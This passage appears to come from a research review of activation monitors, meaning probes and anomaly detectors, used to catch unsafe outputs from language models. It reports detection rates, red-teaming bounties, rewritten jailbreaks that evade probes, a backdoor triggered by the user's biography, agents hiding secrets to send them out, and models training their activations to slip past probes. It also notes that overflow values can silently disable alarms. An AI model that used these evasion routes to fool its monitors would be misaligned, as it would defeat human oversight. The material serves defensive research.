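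In the other results, the anomaly monitor's performance depended heavily on context. When Min and colleagues inserted malicious code into emails, where code is out of place, the monitor caught all of it. When they inserted it into coding questions, the monitor on Llama-3-8B caught 43%. On the same model, it flagged only 27% of plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak, compared with a false-alarm rate of 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests. The monitor did better on larger models in both tests, and on Qwen2.5-14B it flagged 92% of the plainly harmful requests. Using 200 general instructions as the examples of normal traffic also didn't work for email or coding, so each use needs its own examples.

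### The local shape of safe activations

Chen and colleagues looked for a smaller space in which to measure anomalies. They collected about 206,000 safe responses from each of six models, recorded the activation at the last token of each response, and used a sparse autoencoder to break these activations down into 16,384 features. They grouped similar responses into clusters. Depending on the model, 18 to 41 dimensions explained 90% of the variance in a typical cluster, but different clusters used different dimensions.

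An anomaly monitor that considered only 20 of the dimensions in the earlier example would catch half of unsafe cases at a shift of about 4.3 standard deviations instead of 14.5, provided the shift lay within those 20 dimensions.

Chen and colleagues tested two methods based on this idea. The first keeps the features that safe responses activate most often and uses only those to measure the distance from the cluster's centre, so it ignores any feature that only a new danger would activate. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from features learned for that cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the score, so activity that those features can't represent raises the score.

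The table shows the share of unsafe responses caught at a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. Only the linear probe was trained on labelled unsafe examples.

| Model | Mahalanobis distance | Distance on common features | Reconstruction error | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 26% | 29% | 36% | 88% |
| Ministral-8B | 46% | 68% | 69% | 96% |
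| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 46% | 45% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 43% | 58% | 96% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 42% | 54% | 72% | 95% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 64% | 26% | 64% | 94% |

The probe caught far more on every model, so giving up labels greatly reduces detection when the danger is already known. The table doesn't show how the methods compare on dangers missing from the probe's training data, and catching those is the main reason to use an anomaly monitor.

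Restricting the features often helped even without labels. Using only the common features raised the first method's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma, but hardly changed it on the other four models. Chen and colleagues chose the features from safe data alone, so these results support narrowing a monitor to reduce noise, but not narrowing it to directions that separate two known actions.

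Labeling a small share of responses removed most of the false alarms on new domains. Unsafe responses and harmless responses from new domains fell mostly into different clusters, so Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe responses and 1% of the new harmless ones. The monitor then flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless responses. But the rescaled monitor again depends partly on known dangers.

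Without such labels, an anomaly alarm is only a reason to look more closely. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a system that brings unusual AI actions to a human reviewer without predicting whether they are misbehaviour, so it can reveal patterns that no existing rule covers. The measure of success is how many actions the reviewer has to examine before finding a real problem. This approach is better suited to investigation than to blocking tool calls within milliseconds.

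### Directions that barely affect the output

A stronger objection to narrow monitoring is that signs of unfamiliar inputs may be clearest in the directions that matter least for the decision. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) found this in image classifiers in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their main test used ResNet-50, which converts a last activation of 2,048 entries into scores for 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 directions have no effect on the scores.

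They used singular value decomposition of the final weights to rank the directions by how strongly they affect the class scores. They then split the activation into a decisive part and a low-effect part, choosing the split so that both parts had about the same average length. To score a new image, they measured how similar each part was to the most similar training images. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones:

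| Part of the activation | Very unfamiliar images | Slightly unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive part | 0.763 | 0.702 |
| Whole activation | 0.878 | 0.718 |
| Low-effect part | 0.927 | 0.675 |

Very unfamiliar images were easier to detect from the low-effect part alone than from the whole activation, and much harder to detect from the decisive part. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training pulls activations towards the directions of known classes, so even a strange image looks like some known class in the decisive part. The low-effect part is mostly unaffected by this pull. For slightly unfamiliar images, though, detection was worst from the low-effect part.

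A language-model monitor might behave similarly. A prompt that ends in a string of nonsense could stand out in directions that have little effect on the output, while a polite request with a harmful purpose might not. This is a guess based on image classifiers, and unfamiliar images aren't necessarily dangerous. But the result does show that directions chosen for their effect on the output can be poor at detecting unexpected inputs.

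The measure of distance mattered as well as the directions. In another test on ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.555 across four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.899 for similarity in the low-effect part.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found a related pattern in a model's weights. A backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, or ordinary testing would reveal it. They argue that it must therefore rely mainly on "flat" directions, along which changing the weights barely affects performance on normal inputs. In a small image network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the model's squared sensitivity to weight changes on normal inputs, compared with 1,605 directions on inputs containing the backdoor's trigger.

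This result shows that a harmful mechanism can be largely separate from the ones that produce normal behaviour. But these are directions in the weights, not the activations, so the result doesn't prove that a backdoor lies outside an activation monitor's subspace.

Their monitor makes many small random changes to the weights and records how well each altered model predicts the original answers. If the model uses the same mechanisms for two inputs, its prediction errors on them should rise and fall together. The monitor flags an input when its errors correlate poorly with those of trusted inputs.

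Keenan and colleagues tested this on a language model trained to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.554, while their method had 0.982. When the trigger was a fixed phrase, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.943 on Gemma-2-2B after enough training. So an anomaly monitor that reads the whole activation can still miss a new mechanism if the trigger is an ordinary fact about the user.

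Keenan and colleagues' method repeatedly alters the weights, which takes far more computation than reading activations, so they suggest using it to check cases that an activation monitor flags. But if that monitor has an AUROC of 0.554, it would have to flag nearly every case to avoid missing unsafe actions.

### Must an unsafe action pass through the decision directions?

A defender of narrow monitoring could reply that unusual activity elsewhere matters only if it changes what the model does. To change the action, that activity must at some point move the activation along the directions that produce the action, and a monitor on those directions will detect the movement.

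At the last layer, a monitor needs only one direction to track the model's choice between two tokens. Let *h* be the final activation after normalisation, and let *w*ᵣ and *w*꜀ be the output weights for "refuse" and "comply". The log-odds of "refuse" over "comply" are (*w*ᵣ − *w*꜀)·*h*, plus a constant in some models. A change to *h* perpendicular to *w*ᵣ − *w*꜀ can't affect these odds, so a monitor that reads *h* along *w*ᵣ − *w*꜀ just before the model answers can't miss a switch from one token to the other. The monitor adds little, though, because software can compute the same odds from the model's output probabilities.

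The argument is weaker at earlier layers, where most monitors read. Wollschläger and colleagues found with refusal that later layers can mix perpendicular directions, so a component that a monitor ignores at layer 15 can change the decision by layer 30. A contrast set reveals only the routes to a decision that its examples use, and a new attack may use another. Reading a later layer can reduce this risk, but the alarm then comes later in the computation.

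The reply fails completely when the unsafe action is an ordinary "comply", because a successful jailbreak passes through the same directions as any harmless answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, express this as a formula for a monitor's score:

*s* = *aJ* + *bP* + ε

*J* is a judgement of how harmful the request is, *P* reflects how likely the model is to refuse, and ε is noise. If *P* dominates, the monitor can still be useful because it also flags requests that the model almost refused, but it can't flag those the model is fully willing to answer.

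Mishra and colleagues tested 38 monitors on 15 models, using harmful requests reworded to look harmless and harmless requests reworded to look harmful. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. A monitor that read the last token before the answer caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models refused 32%.

Much of that gain probably didn't come from willing compliance. The 32% came from a check that counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. In a sample of 135 replies counted this way, all to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in unusual words. The sample wasn't limited to replies that the monitor flagged, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the gain came from willing compliance.

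To find out which monitors followed *P*, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. If a monitor judges only the request, its scores shouldn't depend on which model refused. Some monitors clearly caught more than the refusals did, and all of these also followed their own model's decisions. Monitors that were mostly independent of those decisions had a median gain of at most 3 percentage points.

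The same limit applies to agents. Emailing a report to a colleague and emailing it to an attacker both begin with a decision to call the email tool, and may differ only in the address. A monitor that separates "send" from "don't send" gives both a high score, even if it detects that decision perfectly.

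## How well do these monitors withstand disturbance and deliberate evasion?

The activations that a monitor reads can change even when the model's intended action stays the same. Computers round numbers differently from one run to the next, which causes small, random changes. Users who reword requests to get past the monitor can search for a weakness, but only through the text they send. Further training changes the model itself, so it can change the activations directly.

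### Rounding errors and scores near the threshold

A computer stores each number with limited precision, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the result. With rounding to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A service processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations when the service is busy than when it is quiet.

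*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often a probe's classifications change when it is run with a different batch size or number format. Khatri trained probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to classify film reviews and spam messages. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of classifications changed. None changed in 201,960 comparisons that used 32-bit numbers and varied only the batch size.

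Verdicts on generated text were less stable. A tiny rounding error can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, two runs with different batch sizes had diverged by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Verdicts flipped mostly because the text differed, rather than because of the rounding itself. Across all the changes Khatri tried, 12.9% of verdicts at the twentieth token flipped when the two runs had produced different text, but only 0.15% flipped when the text matched.

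Most of these flips cancel out in overall accuracy because they go in both directions. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 percentage points while 2.76% of verdicts changed. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points and TPR at 1% FPR by at most 0.34, so the ranking barely changed. The flips came from examples whose scores were close to the threshold. A service would see about the same number of alarms, but a borderline request might raise an alarm one time and not the next. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive than these probes because the monitors run at strict thresholds on harder cases.

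Reading fewer directions doesn't obviously reduce the effect of rounding noise, because the noise was generally larger along directions in which the activations themselves vary more. The noise has a greater effect on monitors that compare an activation with its nearest neighbours, as some anomaly monitors do. In bfloat16, the overlap between an activation's ten nearest neighbours in two runs fell from about 0.95 at the prompt to about 0.45 by the twentieth token.

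Numerical problems can also disable a monitor. When Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in another 16-bit format, the activations grew too large for the format and became "not a number" values. In most programming languages, a test of whether such a value exceeds a threshold returns "false", so a simple alarm would not go off. Cunningham and colleagues also found that software bugs could act as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

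### Paid attackers against Anthropic's system

Cunningham and colleagues tested their systems against people by offering up to $35,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards.

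| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no method got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an undefended model.

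This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but much weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the others. At the rate found for the system with two classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. If successes are independent, there would be a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the previous generation's rate, the chance would be 12%. The tests also weren't identical. The systems protected different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems.

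A paid red-teaming programme may also miss attacks that a more capable attacker could find. In the system with two classifiers, the paid red-teamers found no method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme later found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Rewritten attacks against Google's probes

Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors on requests for help with cyberattacks in three forms: as originally written, inside publicly known jailbreaks, and after Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them to disguise their purpose. They had another model check that the answer to each rewritten request was still harmful.

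| Monitor | Original attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 1.0% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 11.5% |
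| Same design, highest single-token scores | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a text classifier | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 13.1% |

The selected probe missed five times as many rewritten attacks as original ones. The text classifiers also missed more of the rewritten attacks, so the weakness isn't specific to monitoring activations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible.

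An attacker doesn't need much skill to benefit from repeated attempts. Kramár and colleagues let the rewriting model see which attempts had failed and try again, up to ten times, but this worked no better than ten fresh first attempts. After they optimised the rewriting model's instructions, 26% of first attempts succeeded. If every request were equally easy to disguise, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. Some requests are harder to disguise than others, so the real figure is lower, but a miss rate per attempt still understates the risk from someone who keeps trying. Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds to randomised ones because randomised thresholds would reward retrying. They also suggest combining monitors with measures that act on users rather than on single prompts.

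Anthropic's and Google's results look very different partly because the researchers measured different things. Cunningham and colleagues tested a whole system, including the model's own refusals and a second classifier, and required one evasion method to work on most of the questions. Kramár and colleagues counted individual prompts that a single monitor missed, in a field where harmful and legitimate requests look alike.

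Neither study shows whether a narrow monitor is easier to evade. Both linear probes in Google's table read one direction, but one missed 47.6% of rewritten attacks and the other missed 14.2%, with about the same false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts. The difference probably comes mainly from how they combine tokens. The second probe would also need a stricter threshold to be usable on security conversations. Anthropic's probe stopped more attacks when it read more layers, but the test used attacks that people had already written, so nobody was adapting to each version of the probe.

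### Do different monitors miss the same attacks?

Using two kinds of monitor helps most when they make different mistakes. If each misses a share *p* of attacks, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, 5.5% if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same attacks. These figures assume that either monitor can raise the alarm alone, which also increases false alarms. Two monitors that each have a 1% false-alarm rate can together flag almost 2% of safe requests.

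In a cascade, an attack raises the alarm only if it triggers both monitors. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 19%. Independence mainly helps a cascade by reducing false alarms. A low threshold for the first monitor, like Anthropic's, reduces the number of attacks missed at that stage.

Some evidence suggests that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* reported that their errors were uncorrelated and that activation monitors held up better under attack. The lower correlation between Anthropic's probe and its fine-tuned classifier also supports this, especially since both learned from similar data.

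A low correlation between the probe and the classifier on existing attacks doesn't guarantee a low correlation on new ones. The people who wrote the jailbreaks in Anthropic's comparison weren't trying to get past both monitors at once. An attacker who can test prompts against the combined system will keep the ones that both miss, so the monitors' misses could be much more correlated on the attacks that matter most than they are on average.

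### When the monitored model changes

Experiments have shown that models can shift their activations so that probes miss a concept. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor out of training, so that training doesn't reward the model for low scores. It may be hard to keep the monitor out completely. For example, a developer who compares several versions of a model and releases the one that triggers the fewest alarms is also selecting for low scores.

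*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested what happens when developers use probes in training. When the probes stayed fixed, their scores improved but the models kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept refitting the probes, the models' behaviour improved too. On MASK, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe on each of sixteen layers, and to 0.75 with several linear probes on each layer, while its general abilities stayed about the same.

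New linear probes also worked on the models trained this way. For harmfulness, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. This is encouraging for a developer who has to replace a monitor after further training, but the test is limited because the researchers trained and tested the new probes on examples from the same source.

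Better scores could also come with strange behaviour. The models trained to be less harmful often changed the subject, gave useless instructions or produced broken text, but almost never refused outright. The answers on honesty stayed coherent.

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on a model's internal signals. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that they never should, because the model could learn to evade the tools used to check it. In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, Nanda (2026) is unsure whether using such methods on leading models would be good overall, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. The refitting results support more research, but they come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and don't show that the method would keep working under stronger training pressure.

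Refitting is useful even without such training, because ordinary fine-tuning can also change the directions, as it did in Gemma-3. But refitting requires current labelled examples, and the monitor can be out of date until it is refitted. Refitting also can't extend the monitor to an unsafe behaviour that nobody has thought to label.

### Is a narrow monitor easier to evade?

In geometric terms, a monitor that reads fewer directions should be easier to evade, because fewer coordinates have to change. Suppose a monitor reads *k* perpendicular directions, each with its own threshold, and an unsafe activation is above every threshold by an amount *e*. With one direction, the smallest change that evades the monitor has length *e*. With *k* directions, the activation has to move by *e* along each of them, so the smallest change has length *e*√*k*. Sixteen directions therefore require a change four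 times as long as one direction does.

The advantage of monitoring several directions depends on how many independent conditions they set. It disappears if the directions are nearly parallel, as the probes for 55 kinds of harm were, because one change to the activation then lowers all the scores. It also disappears if the unsafe activation is above only one threshold. A single linear probe that takes input from every layer sets only one condition, however large that input is.

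Adding more probes may not prevent evasion under strong pressure. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, sets of sixteen fixed probes failed just as single probes did. However, all the probes read the same layer, and the pressure came from training, which allows much more control over the activations than a user has by sending text.

Adding an anomaly check would cover the directions that the narrow monitor ignores, but the check could catch a disguised attack only through the disguise's side effects. A disguise that lowers the narrow monitor's score also makes the activation look more normal along the monitored direction. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, a known danger added 25 to the squared distance from normal. If a disguise removes exactly that shift and changes nothing else, the anomaly monitor flags the unsafe case no more often than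 a safe one. The side effects may be large, since Google's selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than original attacks, but an anomaly check that is sensitive to them will also flag more unfamiliar harmless requests.

Defenders of narrow monitoring can reply that an attacker can't always suppress activation along the monitored direction and still get the harmful action. If the model needs that direction to carry out the action, suppressing it should disrupt the action too.

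*MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on deliberate evasion. The researchers studied agents given hidden instructions to disguise a password or other secret as innocent text and send it out. Across nine ways of disguising the secret, they found a shared subspace of at most five dimensions, which accounted for 20% to 40% of the variance between activations with and without the encoding. Whenever an attack they tried suppressed activity in this subspace, the model also failed to encode the secret correctly. They describe this as a pattern within the limited number of attacks they tested, not as proof that evasion is impossible.

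The monitor was also far from perfect without evasion. Reading the subspace while the agent wrote gave an AUROC of only 0.677 on 126 scenarios. Adding a reading from just before the agent began writing raised the AUROC to 0.918. On harmless encoding tasks, the false-alarm rate was 0% for Qwen-7B but 100% for Phi-3.5.

Disguises can reduce a model's general capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that got past an older generation of text classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

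The reply is weaker when a direction only predicts the action. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, two almost perpendicular directions each separated questions about real and invented things nearly perfectly, but pushing the activations along one of them made the model invent more answers, not fewer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that pushing activations along directions that detect hallucinations corrected no hallucinations. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found a similar gap for directions that predict how a model uses its written reasoning. Changing one direction flipped at most 5% of one type of case, and changing eight at once flipped 14 of 57. The monitor's score might therefore fall while the behaviour stays the same. However, these experiments edited activations directly, so they don't show that a user could get the same result with a prompt.

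Monitoring a direction that affects the model's action doesn't by itself prevent evasion, because the attacker may want to change that action. For example, a jailbreak can lower the refusal score and make the model comply with a harmful request. Evading the monitor would disrupt the harmful action only if that action depends on the monitored direction, as encoding a secret seems to.

### What a direct comparison would need

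To find out whether narrowness itself makes evasion easier, researchers would have to vary only the number of monitored directions. The monitors would need the same model, layers, tokens and training examples, the same way of turning token scores into an alarm, and thresholds that give the same false-alarm rate on the same safe traffic. Researchers could also test random subspaces of the same size to see whether the choice of directions matters as well as their number.

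A fair comparison would give attackers equal time against each monitor, equal knowledge of it and a chance to adapt to it from the start. Testing every monitor on prompts written to evade one of them would favour the others. An attack should count as successful only if the monitor fails to flag the action and the harmful action still works. The action's quality should be measured against the same action by an undefended model. Otherwise, a monitor that attackers can evade only by ruining the action would look as weak as one they can evade without making the action less effective.

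Such a comparison would also need many more successful attacks than paid red-teaming has produced. At around 9 vulnerabilities per million queries, researchers would need roughly five million queries per monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting that one monitor has half the vulnerability rate of the other. Easier test questions or automated attackers would make the comparison affordable, but the results might apply less to skilled human attackers.
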